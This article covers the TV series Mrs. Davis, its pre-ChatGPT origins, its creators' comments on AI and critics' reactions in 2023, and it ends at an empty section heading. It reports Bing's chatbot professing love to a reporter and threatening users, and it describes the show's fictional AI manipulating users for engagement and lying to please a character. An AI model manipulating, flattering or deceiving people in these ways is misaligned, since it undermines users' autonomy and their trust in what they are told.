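# How the television series Mrs. Davis was received during the 2023 generative AI boom

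## The series and its origin before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

*Mrs. Davis* is an American science fiction comedy drama about a nun who tries to shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) that almost everyone else on Earth obeys. Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof created it for the streaming service Peacock, which released its eight episodes between 20 April and 18 May 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than five months before the premiere. ChatGPT is a conversational program that shares its technology with an older OpenAI system, GPT-3, as the podcast Clearer Thinking explained. It is a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material from patterns learned in large collections of data. By April ChatGPT was in the headlines, and the series looked like a comment on the news, although its creators had thought of it during the first Covid-19 lockdown.

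Hernandez came from network comedy. In /Film's *Mrs. Davis Co-Creator Tara Hernandez On Crafting Peacock's Wild New Sci-Fi Series* (2023), she recalled nine years on *The Big Bang Theory*. She also wrote for its spin-off *Young Sheldon*, and *Mrs. Davis* was her first job as showrunner, the writer in overall charge of a series. Lindelof was much better known, for co-creating *Lost* and for making *The Leftovers* and *Watchmen*, but he no longer wanted to run shows. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI*, he compared himself to an athlete who retires into coaching. So Hernandez took the lead, and Lindelof wrote alongside her as an executive producer.

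### The AI and its users

The series is set in an alternate 2023 in which an AI, called Mrs. Davis by its American users, has apparently ended war, famine and poverty. According to The New Republic's *"Mrs. Davis" Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up*, it talks to nearly everyone in the world through a Bluetooth earpiece, and life goes well for users as long as they follow its instructions. It has four billion users, according to Creative Collaboration's *Let's talk about 'Mrs. Davis' and the show's wild approach to AI* (2023), a repost of a TechCrunch interview with the creators and cast.

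The audience never hears the AI. In an NPR interview transcript published by WVXU, *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, Hernandez said she imagines it taking whatever voice each user needs to hear, much as people choose an accent for Siri. Lindelof preferred not to know what it sounds like, and was thinking of Moses coming down the mountain to report what God had told him. Joe Anderson, who photographed half the episodes, told Marcks in *The A.I. and the Nun* that the camera often zooms into a character's earpiece to give the unseen AI some presence on screen.

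Once a user is listening, the AI sets tasks, which it calls quests. Users who complete them earn wings, which Digital Trends described as a status award that other people can see through an app. TechCrunch compared wings to the verification mark on a social media account. Wings are extremely hard to earn, so the AI also gives them at once to any user who accepts an expiration date, a fixed day on which to die. The last episode reveals what these dates really are. Simone's former boyfriend Wiley, a cowboy who leads a resistance group against the AI, turns out to have accepted this offer.

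The AI keeps its users without force, by paying attention to them, giving them something to do and letting other people see that they have done it. Golden Globes' *Mrs. Davis* reprinted a letter from the series' publicity material, written in the AI's name. In it, the AI gives away its method for comic effect, calling the reader "partner" and then explaining that the word "creates a bond of reliance". The AI also lies to please people. In the sixth episode, it confirms a false belief held by Simone's mother because she refuses to accept the truth.

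The writers made the quests clichéd on purpose. Lindelof told NPR that an algorithm built to give people what they want will end up using stories they already know. The AI therefore uses the Holy Grail, which he called the most overused device in storytelling, and tells everyone that they are the chosen one.

Sister Simone, played by Betty Gilpin, lives in a convent outside Reno and wants nothing to do with the AI. It destroyed her parents' living as stage magicians by answering every question anyone asked, including how the tricks worked, and she also blames it for her father's death. Because she will not wear an earpiece, the AI reaches her through proxies, users who walk up to her as strangers, ask whether she minds if they proxy, and then repeat its words aloud. In the first episode, a schoolteacher does this and delivers the bargain that drives the plot: if Simone finds the Holy Grail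 and destroys it, the AI will delete itself.

Users call the AI "she", and Simone keeps correcting them to "it". The Los Angeles Times' *The creators of 'Mrs. Davis' have a radical idea for AI* quotes one of the resistance leaders making the same point more rudely: "Nobody calls Facebook 'Doug'!"

### From a phone call to a series

Almost everything known about the project's first year comes from interviews the two creators gave in the spring of 2023, three years later. Hernandez gave /Film the fullest chronology. As *The Big Bang Theory* was ending, she wrote a dark, dystopian script with nuns as its leads. Susan Rovner, then an executive at Warner Bros., told her she had to meet Lindelof, who was finishing *Watchmen* and reading new writers. The two met and got on. The next day, she said, "the pandemic hit". They resumed talking by phone two weeks into California's shutdown, which would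 be around the start of April 2020, since the state's stay-at-home order took effect on 19 March.

Lindelof liked Hernandez's writing but did not want to make something dark during a frightening year. They kept the nuns and a near-future setting. On their calls, they kept drifting to toilet paper, masks and door handles. During one call, while both were out walking their dogs, Hernandez wished for an app that would tell them what to do. Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted one too but would not have trusted it, because every app on his phone was there to sell him something. That led them to wonder what a benevolent app would look like.

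Accounts differ on how quickly the app became a villain. Lindelof told Vulture, in a remark that Golden Globes repeats, that within half an hour they had decided the nun should be fighting it, since such an app "would ultimately replace God". In the TechCrunch interview that Creative Collaboration reposted, the idea developed more gradually. It started as an app that told people which activities were safe under the latest Covid rules, then became one that also gave advice about relationships and work, and then one that replaced religion altogether, which led to Mrs. Davis. Both accounts could be true if they settled the basic idea in half an hour and worked out the rest over the following months, though the half hour sounds like a detail that has been exaggerated in retelling.

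The written record begins on 27 May 2021 with Warner Bros.'s *"Mrs. Davis" Receives New Series Order from Peacock* (2021). Peacock had ordered ten episodes without first paying for a pilot. Rovner had by then moved to Peacock's parent company, NBCUniversal, and wanted the show there. Primetimer's *Damon Lindelof to explore faith vs technology*, which summarises The Hollywood Reporter's story on the order, mentions a bidding war between several outlets. In the Warner Bros. announcement, Lindelof said that talking about *Mrs. Davis* with Hernandez had helped keep him sane through the pandemic. This is good support for what the later interviews say about how early the idea was, because he said it long before anyone had a reason to care about the date. The announcement doesn't show what part AI played in the story, because it withholds the plot and describes the series only as "an exploration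 of faith versus technology".

The show's AI premise became public on 21 March 2022, when Peacock cast Betty Gilpin. BroadwayWorld's *Betty Gilpin to Star in Peacock's Highly Anticipated Drama Series MRS. DAVIS* (2022) reported that she would play a nun at war with an all-powerful artificial intelligence. This report is the best single piece of evidence that the premise owes nothing to ChatGPT, because it appeared eight months before ChatGPT's release and doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

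The Barcelona-Catalunya Film Commission's *MRS. DAVIS* entry dates the shoot to 2022, which fits Anderson's recollection that the director Owen Harris was still looking for a cinematographer that year. Catalan News' *Girona gets ready for US TV series 'Mrs. Davis' shoot* (2022) reported on 16 November that a crew had built what looked like a medieval pyre in a square in Girona. Filming was due to begin that night, with some 400 local extras ready for the larger scenes from the next day. The series opens with knights burning at the stake in Paris in 1307, so the crew was very probably preparing to film the opening scene two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

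Xavier Dolléans, who photographed two of the episodes made in Spain, however, told Bensimhon in *Interview with Xavier Dolléans, AFC* that the Los Angeles part of the shoot ran from March to August 2021. Those dates cannot be right, because Peacock ordered the series only in late May 2021 and announced its lead actress ten months later. Dolléans, or whoever wrote up the interview, was most likely off by a year.

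Hernandez was grateful that ChatGPT took off only after all the scripts were in, according to Weiss's paraphrase in *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm*. This timing rests on her word, but the filming dates make it easy to believe. A week after ChatGPT's release, TVLine's *Betty Gilpin Plays A Nun Fighting An A.I. Algorithm* (2022) reported the premiere date of 20 April and described Simone's enemy as a popular AI algorithm. After its release, ChatGPT could have influenced the editing and publicity, and perhaps the last of the filming, but it came too late to shape the story.

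### How far ahead the creators were

According to the TechCrunch interview, the creators said they had come up with the show three years before ChatGPT's public release. The gap was actually two years and eight months, from the start of April 2020 to 30 November 2022. Three years is the time between the phone calls and the premiere, which is how the Los Angeles Times and Next TV's *'Mrs. Davis' Hatched From 'Creative Blind Date'* counted it. Someone probably confused the premiere with ChatGPT's release, but the idea did come well before ChatGPT.

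The idea for the show came before the public's interest in generative AI, but not before the technology itself. OpenAI had made GPT-3 public in the middle of 2020, while Hernandez and Lindelof were still discussing the idea by phone, so the technology under ChatGPT is about as old as the show. The writers were also following the field. At the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in March 2023, Lindelof told Dunlap, in *Peacock sci-fi series 'Mrs. Davis' premieres at SXSW*, that several of the staff had been building their own AI programs, and that the writers had talked constantly about what such programs could do, particularly the art they were starting to make.

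Accounts also differ on whether Hernandez had put an AI in her script before she met Lindelof. If she had, the idea would be older than the pandemic. Hunter wrote in *Nuns invade SXSW*, a festival report for the Daily Dot, that Hernandez's pilot already had the concept of a nun against an AI. Next TV likewise described the script that Lindelof read as the script for *Mrs. Davis*. NPR called it a script about nuns, and Lindelof said in the same broadcast that it was set after an apocalypse. He told Den of Geek that the nuns were looking after children who had dates stamped on the bottoms of their feet, but he didn't mention an AI in that script. According to the article, the AI came in during the pandemic phone calls, and Lindelof summed up the result as "nun plus A.I."

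The second version is much more likely. Both reports of an early AI are in the reporters' own words, and Hunter's article quotes Hernandez describing how the algorithm came out of her walks and talks with Lindelof. She told /Film the same story. The reporters knew what the show became and may have read its premise back into the original script. The show may still have kept something from that script besides the nuns. The dates on the children's feet look a lot like the expiration dates that users accept from Mrs. Davis, although Lindelof did not draw the connection.

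### The AI that the creators knew

In 2020, people who talked to a machine were usually talking to Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa. Lindelof mentioned both on NPR and said that people give these products human names but don't have much of a relationship with them, because everybody uses the same one. Mrs. Davis is a voice assistant that people do have a relationship with. Hernandez named it after her first and second grade teacher, who, she told Dunlap, could make a child in a class of 30 or 40 feel like the only pupil.

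The rest of the design owes more to social media. While the show was in development, the technology headlines that worried its creators were about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that sites were harvesting data to sell people ideas as well as things. He was also listening to *Rabbit Hole*, a podcast about how the internet affects its users. The show's wings and quests seem to belong to this context, as an app's badges and engagement tricks turned into a way of life. In the show, the AI has nearly eliminated the need for other social media.

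Both creators enjoyed *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a popular book about how AI works by Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who runs the humour blog AI Weirdness. The book came out in November 2019, a few months before the creators' first calls, though TechCrunch dated it to around the time they were writing the show. Its title is a chat-up line that one of Shane's own programs produced. Hernandez said that Shane's relationship with her algorithm reminded her of someone raising a very funny pet, and that the book taught the writers that algorithms could be "super dumb and silly". That description fits much of the machine-written text of the time, but not the fluent answers that later made ChatGPT famous.

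Fiction about AI also influenced the series, mostly as an example of what to avoid. Lindelof complained on NPR that AI in film and television only ever gets hold of the nuclear codes and tries to wipe people out or enslave them. He and Hernandez wondered why an AI would want to do that. They thought it would be more interesting if the AI wanted to be seen and loved, as people do, and tried to give its users what it thought they wanted. For technical help, they hired writers whose backgrounds differed from their own. Nadra Widatalla came from gaming, and Jonny Sun was a doctoral candidate at MIT who had worked on machine learning and evolutionary robotics.

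### The title generator

Sun also built the only AI that contributed to the finished series, a program to name the episodes. In the interview that Creative Collaboration reposted, Lindelof said the writers typed a synopsis of three or four sentences into a prompt box and then gave the program the episode's whole script. The program was supposed to work out the story from these and return a title.

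At first, the program's suggestions were far too long for titles, with some running to 35 words and others to 100. Sun spent months on the program and trained several models before the team found one it liked. According to Weiss, the program generated the name Larry Bel-Air for itself, and nobody could explain why. Sun probably had a working version before ChatGPT appeared, but neither creator said when the work was done.

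The program's titles sound like episode titles but reflect only a few details of the plot. Episode 3, in which Simone discovers Wiley's wings, is titled "A Baby with Wings, a Sad Boy with Wings and a Great Helmet". Episode 2, which features German henchmen, is titled "Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung", a mix of a few real German words and invented ones. In episode 7, Simone goes into the stomach of a whale to fetch the Grail. Its title, "Great Gatsby 2001: A Space Odyssey", combines the names of a novel and a film and has no obvious connection to that plot.

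The creators described using the algorithm only for titles, although JoBlo's *Mrs. Davis creators help to explain the wild AI-generated, genre-bending nature* said it drove their writing. At SXSW, Lindelof said the writers had to keep whatever the program came up with unless it was inappropriate, according to Looper's *Mrs. Davis*. Golden Globes, however, reported that someone, whom it does not name, later "corrupted" the titles to make them sound less human and more like an AI. If that happened, the rule was looser than Lindelof described.

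The titles reflect human taste even if nobody changed a word of them. Hernandez said that the team loved the "almost-right-but-indecipherably-wrong" quality of machine language and wanted the titles to have it, and they tried several models before settling on a favourite. They would presumably have rejected a model that wrote sensible titles. The titles are therefore weak evidence of how well a program could write in 2022, and better evidence of how the writers, drawing on Shane's book, thought an AI should sound.

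## What Hernandez and Lindelof said about AI at the launch, March and April 2023

The publicity for *Mrs. Davis* began in earnest in March 2023, when AI was in the news almost every day. On 7 February, Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Nine days later, Kevin Roose of the New York Times published an account of a two-hour conversation with it. Roose asked it about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that a person hides. The chatbot eventually told Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

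OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the proposed pause was too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in TIME on 29 March.

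Hernandez and Lindelof spoke at the SXSW festival, where the show premiered, a month after the Bing story but before the pause letter. Peacock scheduled them for a panel on the future of technology and entertainment on 12 March, hosted by The Hollywood Reporter and Canon, according to Drop the Spotlight's *Peacock Brings Highly Anticipated Original Series Mrs. Davis to SXSW*. They gave a talk about their careers the next day. The first two episodes screened on 14 March, the day GPT-4 came out. The Hollywood premiere followed on 13 April, according to a photo caption in Culturess' *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof use Mrs. Davis to question human connection* (2023).

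### Hernandez's views

Hernandez told the Los Angeles Times that the show came from "an anxiety of ours" that the world could end up like the one in the show. She said she had not predicted that this would happen by April 2023, but "it certainly felt possible". Even this modest claim gives the show a little too much credit. By April, a chatbot had become popular, with perhaps a hundred million users, but it had nothing like the authority that Mrs. Davis has over half the world.

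Hernandez's anxiety was partly about loneliness. She told Culturess that phones kept people in touch during the pandemic but didn't make them feel much less isolated, and that people now look to a screen for the connection they might have found at church a century ago. But she also wanted the show to take the appeal of technology seriously. She told Next TV about a "collective fear of technology" alongside a need for entertainment, and said the writers had asked what would happen if the technology people were addicted to could also bring them joy.

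She was similarly divided about AI itself. She told Johnston, in *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI*, that people could use it against each other but that it could also "continue to make us better people". Bullard reports in *Can AI be evil?* that she said at the Hollywood Reporter panel that she believed people could make good decisions for themselves, and thought they would be all right if they governed and regulated themselves.

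The show gives some reason to doubt this. /Film's *How Pokemon Go Inspired The A.I. Villain In Damon Lindelof's Mrs. Davis* cites press coverage in which Hernandez said that Mrs. Davis would not turn people into sheep, because they would "willingly surrender themselves to her influence". If four billion people willingly give up their independence, self-regulation has failed even though no one was forced. Hernandez may have seen the story as a warning that would help people choose better. She told TechCrunch, in an interview reposted by Creative Collaboration, that the show "was always intended to provoke discussion" about whether technology is good for us. She thought a nun suited this purpose because Simone asks the same kind of question about her faith.

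Hernandez also liked AI best when it was bad at things. She told The Hollywood Reporter that the program that named the episodes was like a toddler trying to form sentences, which is cute, but that a two-year-old who could read the dictionary perfectly would be terrifying. JoBlo relayed the comparison after the first four episodes came out in April, when the chatbots in the news were already producing fluent sentences.

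### Lindelof's views

Lindelof said more about AI than Hernandez did, and his remarks are harder to reconcile. At SXSW, he described his position as "cautiously entertained", according to Hunter. On the red carpet there, he told Dunlap that he was more worried than when work on the show began, and that everyone else was now anxious about the things that had made him anxious two years earlier. But he had also told The Hollywood Reporter, in an interview that Weiss relayed the day before the premiere, that he wondered whether real chatbots were undermining the show's thesis. He said that articles about how stupid they were had begun to appear, and that a chatbot turns out to be an idiot when asked for anything outside its programming.

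He repeated the point to Johnston, saying people still didn't understand that AI is "really stupid". In his view, an AI built to win *Jeopardy!*, pass the bar exam or perform surgery can do that one job very well without being intelligent. He used two of the same examples in Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, where he added that algorithms lack the experience of having lived on this planet.

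*Jeopardy!* supports Lindelof's argument, because IBM built Watson to play the game. The bar exam is a poor example, because OpenAI reported when it released GPT-4 that the model had scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam without any training aimed at that exam. The model could also write software and poetry. Lindelof's description fitted the AI of the previous decade, when engineers usually built a system for a single job, better than it fitted the chatbots reporters were asking him about.

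Lindelof's worries also applied to unintelligent AI, which can be dangerous because it pursues a simple goal without understanding what it does to people. At the Hollywood Reporter panel, he gave the example of YouTube's algorithm, which he said detects only what keeps someone watching, not what is in the video, and so may lead them down a rabbit hole. Suggesting that they go outside after seven hours would not serve its goal. Bullard reports that Lindelof jokingly called this "inherently evil" but held the people who program such systems responsible.

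Lindelof also predicted hundreds of millions of algorithms with different voices and personalities, rather than one HAL or Skynet. One user might have a kindergarten teacher and another a drill sergeant. This was one of his better guesses, and it is close to how Hernandez imagined Mrs. Davis talking to her users. Lindelof seemed most bothered by a religious possibility, and asked Den of Geek how close the world was to an AI that said it was Jesus. Mentioning ChatGPT, he called it "scary" that someone could program it with all of scripture and it would tell people what Jesus would do.

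### The Bing chatbot and the wish for love

The creators had wanted their AI to seek love instead of trying to kill everyone, and Lindelof thought the news had started to resemble their idea. In the NPR interview carried by WVXU, he said that ChatGPT had then begun threatening New York Times reporters and telling them that it loved them more than their wives did, and he recalled thinking, "OK, now we're talking."

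Lindelof confused ChatGPT with Bing's chatbot, which had declared its love to only one Times reporter, Roose. Bing's chatbot had threatened other users that February, and Lindelof seems to have merged the two stories. The mistake is understandable, because Microsoft had built its chatbot on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. But it matters a little for the comparison with the show, because ChatGPT, which far more people were using, generally told anyone who asked that it was a language model without feelings. Microsoft restricted the length of conversations with the Bing chatbot, whose behaviour had reminded Lindelof of Mrs. Davis, within days.

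Lindelof did not seem to believe that these programs had desires. In the Los Angeles Times, he compared AI to a hammer, which can build a house or bash someone's brains in, and said of ChatGPT, "it doesn't want anything. We want things." Taken literally, this contradicts the premise of an AI that longs for love, but that AI is fictional, and his NPR remark was largely a joke about how well the news suited the show. Roose's conversation doesn't settle whether the program wanted anything, because a program trained on human writing can produce a declaration of love either way, especially after someone has pressed it about its hidden self.

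He added that no AI could make the world's greatest cheeseburger, because it could never taste one. Hernandez replied that the restaurant chain In-N-Out already made the world's best cheeseburger.

### Whether to turn it off

The headline of the Los Angeles Times column credits the creators with the "radical idea" of shutting AI down. Lindelof's comments in the column are milder. He described Simone as a way of imagining that someone could decide whether the thing should be on or off, then added, "man I hope she really turns it off!" The columnist, Brian Merchant, saw Simone as a Luddite and compared her mission to the pause letter, but he did not quote either creator on the letter.

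The headline also sounds like Yudkowsky's article, published about three weeks earlier. Yudkowsky wanted to stop the training of powerful AI because he expected it to kill everyone on Earth. Lindelof was talking about data mining, advertising, disinformation and children who spend too long on screens. He told Merchant that losing a phone signal brings ten minutes of panic and then relief, and that people might see more of each other without these devices. Nothing he said suggests he thought ChatGPT could end the human race, so he shouldn't be counted as a supporter of the shutdown Yudkowsky proposed.

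His hope mostly fits the creators' statement to TechCrunch that *Mrs. Davis* isn't an anti-technology show. Mrs. Davis is a single system that tells most of the world what to do, and a person can want to get rid of it without objecting to computers. Lindelof was also open to what he called "interesting half-measures", such as using ChatGPT to suggest ideas in a writers' room. At the SXSW premiere, he said that "we love tech, we need tech", but that people also need a champion to push back against it. Drop the Spotlight's *Peacock Celebrates Mrs. Davis with Sold Out SXSW World Premiere* includes the remark among Peacock's quotations from the evening.

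Lindelof's comments about phones fit less closely. Unlike Mrs. Davis, the phones and social apps he complained about are real, and his complaints cover much of how people use them. In Den of Geek's *The Creators of Mrs. Davis Want You to Know Something*, he said that he and Hernandez worried that people were using technology too much and for the wrong things. He sounded as if he would keep his phone but welcome having it taken away for a while.

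Lindelof and Hernandez differed most on whether people could regulate themselves. Hernandez thought they could. Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that every parent he talked to felt that screen use was out of control and did not know how to get control back. He wanted Simone, the nun in the series, to turn the AI off "because we need someone to do that for us". The show had begun with a similar wish from Hernandez, for an app that would tell them what to do. According to Bullard, the series was not meant to settle the creators' disagreement. Hernandez said it would follow Simone's point of view.

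### Benevolent or malevolent

Almost everything Hernandez and Lindelof said suggests that the writers started from the idea of a benevolent AI. The show grew out of talk about a benevolent app, and Hernandez told Rotten Tomatoes that the writers wanted a female presence who was "benevolent" and caring but could be strict when people stepped out of line. /Film quoted Lindelof as saying that they wanted the opposite of "exoskeletons crushing human skulls". However, Hunter reported Lindelof as saying at SXSW that once they had assembled the writers' room, they had to ask seriously "what a malevolent AI would look like", which seems to suggest a different starting point.

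Peacock's selection of quotations from the premiere includes several of the lines in Hunter's article but not this one. Lindelof may have said it at another festival event, or Peacock may have left it out. Most likely he said "benevolent" and Hunter misheard him, since "benevolent" and "malevolent" sound alike in a noisy room. He could have said "malevolent", because the AI is the show's villain and the writers must have discussed what made her dangerous. Even then, one line from a festival report would be poor evidence that they set out to write an evil machine.

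### Questions written by ChatGPT

By the time of the press interviews, journalists were using ChatGPT to write questions about the show. When Johnston tried it for Inverse, it kept describing *Mrs. Davis* as a "multigenerational family drama", which was probably a guess from the title. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, when Peacock had announced the series but kept the plot secret.

Johnston used the questions anyway and found that other reporters had had the same idea. Hernandez didn't mind. She joked that when she got a question from ChatGPT, she felt as if she were speaking to it directly, "and I want to speak very favorably".

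Johnston realised that reading out ChatGPT's questions was a lot like being a proxy, except that Johnston earned no wings for it. Unlike a proxy, Johnston had also asked for the questions and could have thrown them away. Peacock staged a closer imitation at the Hollywood premiere, where men in suits held devices to their ears and asked arriving guests for permission to proxy. Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the guests were about equally amused and uncomfortable.

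### Gilpin and McDorman

Betty Gilpin was more alarmed about AI than either creator, but had become so only recently. She had interviewed three nuns to prepare for the part and never asked them about AI, because people were not talking about it much at the time. She said in Digital Trends' *Betty Gilpin and Damon Lindelof on their wild new sci-fi show* that she would ask them about ChatGPT now, and she called the change since filming "terrifying". She told TechCrunch that she used to think of AI as a niche interest for people smarter than she was. She acknowledged that it might help cure diseases, but she did not want it to replace human contact or faith.

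Jake McDorman, who plays Wiley, told Johnston that AI had helped him install a soundbar, and that over dinner with his agents he had asked it to write a biography of one of them as a fairy tale. He was less relaxed about religion, wondering in ABC Audio's *‘Mrs. Davis’ stars Betty Gilpin and Jake McDorman debate the benefits* (2023) what would happen to faith if technology took the mystery out of it. Most of the cast nevertheless told Johnston they would use Mrs. Davis if she were real.

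## How reviewers connected the show to ChatGPT, April 2023

Critics liked *Mrs. Davis*. Just after the premiere, 88% of its 33 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, according to ComicBook.com's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis is Certified Fresh on Rotten Tomatoes*. As of October 2026, 92% of 60 reviews were favourable, so nearly all the reviews added since the premiere must have been favourable. Critics' ratings on Metacritic averaged 78 out of 100 across 23 reviews.

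These scores measure approval of the show, not agreement about AI. In *Damon Lindelof's Mrs. Davis Is a Wild Allegory of Faith*, Berman (2023) recommended the show to TIME's readers but called its conclusion about technology "thuddingly obvious". In *MRS. DAVIS Review*, Martin (2023) disliked almost everything except Betty Gilpin, but complained about the noise, the swearing and the "one-joke premise", not about how the show portrays AI.

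### Who mentioned ChatGPT

In a sample of 21 reviews, most of them from April 2023, eight mention ChatGPT. Three more refer to chatbots or to the AI debate of the time without naming ChatGPT, and ten mention none of these. All six reviews by technology writers or on technology sites mention ChatGPT, compared with two of the other fifteen. This gap is wide, though the sample isn't random.

Both of those reviews came out in May. Rotten Tomatoes dates The New Republic's to 15 May, and Primetimer's followed the finale. But at least one television critic made the connection in April. An unsigned review written before the premiere describes the AI as "ChatGPT on steroids". It survives in a repost, BlinkVib's *Mrs. Davis will make your head explode*, and the sample leaves it out because its original publisher is unclear.

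Whether a review mentioned ChatGPT seems to have depended more on the publication than on the reviewer. Kelly Woo covers television, but for a technology site, and Tom's Guide's *Mrs. Davis review* (2023) describes the AI as a cleverer child of Siri and ChatGPT. Woo thought the best label for the show was "family drama", which is close to ChatGPT's guess when Johnston asked it for interview questions. Johnston's own review doesn't mention ChatGPT.

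Television critics mostly compared the show with Lindelof's earlier series. When they compared its AI with a real product, they usually chose a voice assistant. Berman called it an all-powerful Siri, and TheWrap's *'Mrs. Davis' Review* likened it to Siri and Alexa. The creators had known those products in 2020, so these comparisons were closer to the show's origins than comparisons with ChatGPT. Connolly's *Mrs. Davis Review*, in TV Guide, connected the show to the wider debate about AI, saying there was "no avoiding the timeliness" of its subject while people were arguing about whose job would disappear next.

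### An AI that helps people

The Verge's reviewer thought people who worried about AI too often ignored its benefits. The review, which Techyes reposted as *Peacock's Mrs. Davis is a wild, outlandish, and gorgeous indictment of AI*, calls Mrs. Davis the world's first helpful AI and says it finds its users jobs, homes and emotional fulfilment. The reviewer was troubled that billions of people had handed over their lives to a system without knowing where it came from or what it was for. Despite the headline, the review says the show isn't against technology. It asks viewers whether they care a little too much about an app, and mentions ChatGPT and TikTok's feed as things people had become fond of.

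Christine Persaud of Digital Trends took a darker view of the same helpfulness. She saw users trapped in a loop, always trying to please the AI to earn wings that few would ever get. She wondered whether chatbots might take over the world through "soft compliance", and warned that society could end up with its own Mrs. Davis unless someone regulated the technology. She knew the idea for the show was older than ChatGPT but still treated the show as a forecast.

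Engadget's *'Mrs. Davis' review* also acknowledged that the show came first. It asked whether typing a request into ChatGPT, or the image generator Midjourney, and hoping for a good result was so different from praying. Both involve hope, and perhaps mystery about how the answer arrives, but unlike people who pray, users of these tools usually get a reply within seconds and can ask for another version. The review also admitted that the series focused far more on "goofy shenanigans" than on such questions, so the link to ChatGPT came mostly from the reviewer.

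### Autonomy, advertising and originality

Phillip Maciak made a fuller argument in The New Republic. He began with the pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown, then answered them with an objection from the computational linguist Emily M. Bender, who argues that warnings about uncontrollably powerful AI advertise how powerful the companies' products are. She says they also distract people from harms that don't depend on superhuman machines, such as the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Maciak thought the show reflected Bender's priorities because it is more concerned with people than with the machine.

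The advertising argument fits Musk better than Yudkowsky. Musk signed the pause letter while developing his own chatbot, as Merchant pointed out in the Los Angeles Times, whereas Yudkowsky called for a shutdown, which would be an unlikely way to promote a product. A warning that helps a company's sales can still be correct, so Bender's point doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

Maciak thought the danger in the show was that users lose their autonomy "or any desire for it". He explained this through Simone's childhood, when she pretended to be a stranger in the audience at her father's magic show. The pretence ended when her father collected her after each performance. If it had never ended, she would have remained a stranger to him. Mrs. Davis keeps its users in that kind of pretence by staging quests that make them feel important. One man bankrupts Simone's convent by blowing up a truck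 full of strawberry jam with a giant magnifying glass. He badly wants his wings, but he behaves as though the damage had nothing to do with him.

Maciak also saw the show as a defence of human art. He wrote that ChatGPT could mimic and synthesise, whereas *Mrs. Davis* reminded him how it feels to see something "genuinely, dangerously new". The Ringer (2023) similarly joked that Mrs. Davis, the show's AI, could never create something like *Mrs. Davis*.

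But the show wasn't quite as unprecedented as Maciak thought. TheWrap compared it to an adaptation of a nonexistent cult comic, and named *Preacher*, a comic about a clergyman searching for God, among its likely relatives. The Verge's reviewer, Rowles (2023) in *'Mrs. Davis' Review*, and The Spool's *Mrs. Davis is appealingly weird but emotionally inert* also mentioned *Preacher*. The episode titles are a bigger problem for the argument, because a program wrote them and they are among the oddest things in the show. The Ringer enjoyed them as "gloriously stupid". Strangeness alone is therefore poor evidence of a human author, although no program of the time could have sustained it for eight hours and made it moving.

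### The right to refuse

Brian Merchant had spent three years researching a book about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. In his Los Angeles Times column, he argued that they deliberately fought particular machines, which were degrading their jobs and giving others control over them, although people now use the word for anyone who dislikes or can't understand technology. He saw Simone as a Luddite in the original sense. She objects to one system, for reasons she can state, and it has already destroyed her parents' trade. According to FilmHounds (2023), the members of the resistance have also lost their livelihoods to the AI.

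Merchant argued more broadly that people can refuse a technology. He thought the public should ask whether it wanted AI everywhere, as well as whether AI would be good or bad for society. He had in mind that spring's chatbots, which he expected to lower the wages of copywriters and illustrators, spread disinformation and enrich a few large companies. The actors who asked to proxy at the Hollywood premiere had let guests practise refusing on a small scale. The actors had gone by the end of the screening, but phones lit up all over the theatre within seconds.

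Rowles called Simone "not exactly a Luddite, but an AI atheist". This suits her better at the start of the series, when she only wants the AI to leave her alone. It responds by wrecking her convent's business until she agrees to talk. Until then, the show defends a right to refuse. Her bargain goes beyond refusal, because if she succeeds, four billion people will lose something they chose to use, whether or not they want it gone. The Luddites also tried to put machines out of action for everyone, so Merchant's comparison still works. But a right to refuse a technology for oneself doesn't include a right to switch it off for everyone else, and Merchant's column conflates the two.

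### An allegory of faith

Berman read the AI as a replacement for God in a world that has largely given up organised religion. In her account, faith and science, or magic and technology, look like opposites in the show, but both give people something to believe in and comfort them by confirming their prejudices. She thought the show's treatment of Christianity left room for interpretation but its treatment of technology did not.

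Johnston's *Mrs. Davis is Damon Lindelof's Silliest Sci-Fi Show* also took faith as the main subject. Johnston grouped AI with religion and stage magic as things that people accept without being able to explain.

Russell (2023) went further in *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's "Mrs. Davis"*, writing that the show "isn't really about AI", or about the church. Russell, a Catholic, was more interested in what happens to people who always get an answer. God is silent and invites doubt, while Mrs. Davis replies at once and rewards good deeds with wings. Russell asked what becomes of conscience when strangers are kind to each other because an app gives them a reason to be. He believed that people have to practise virtue independently, and that rewarding them with status doesn't make them good.

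Russell also argued that anyone who talks to Mrs. Davis is really dealing with "a kind of frozen human simulacrum", because a person wrote its commands. This argument fits the fictional AI better than ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers trained ChatGPT on an enormous amount of text and usually could not explain why it gave a particular answer.

The religious reading explains more of what is on screen than the ChatGPT comparison does, since the series has a convent, a pope, the Holy Grail and a heroine married to Jesus. It also depends much less on when the show came out. Unlike Persaud, Berman and Russell could have written nearly the same reviews if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

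### The doubters

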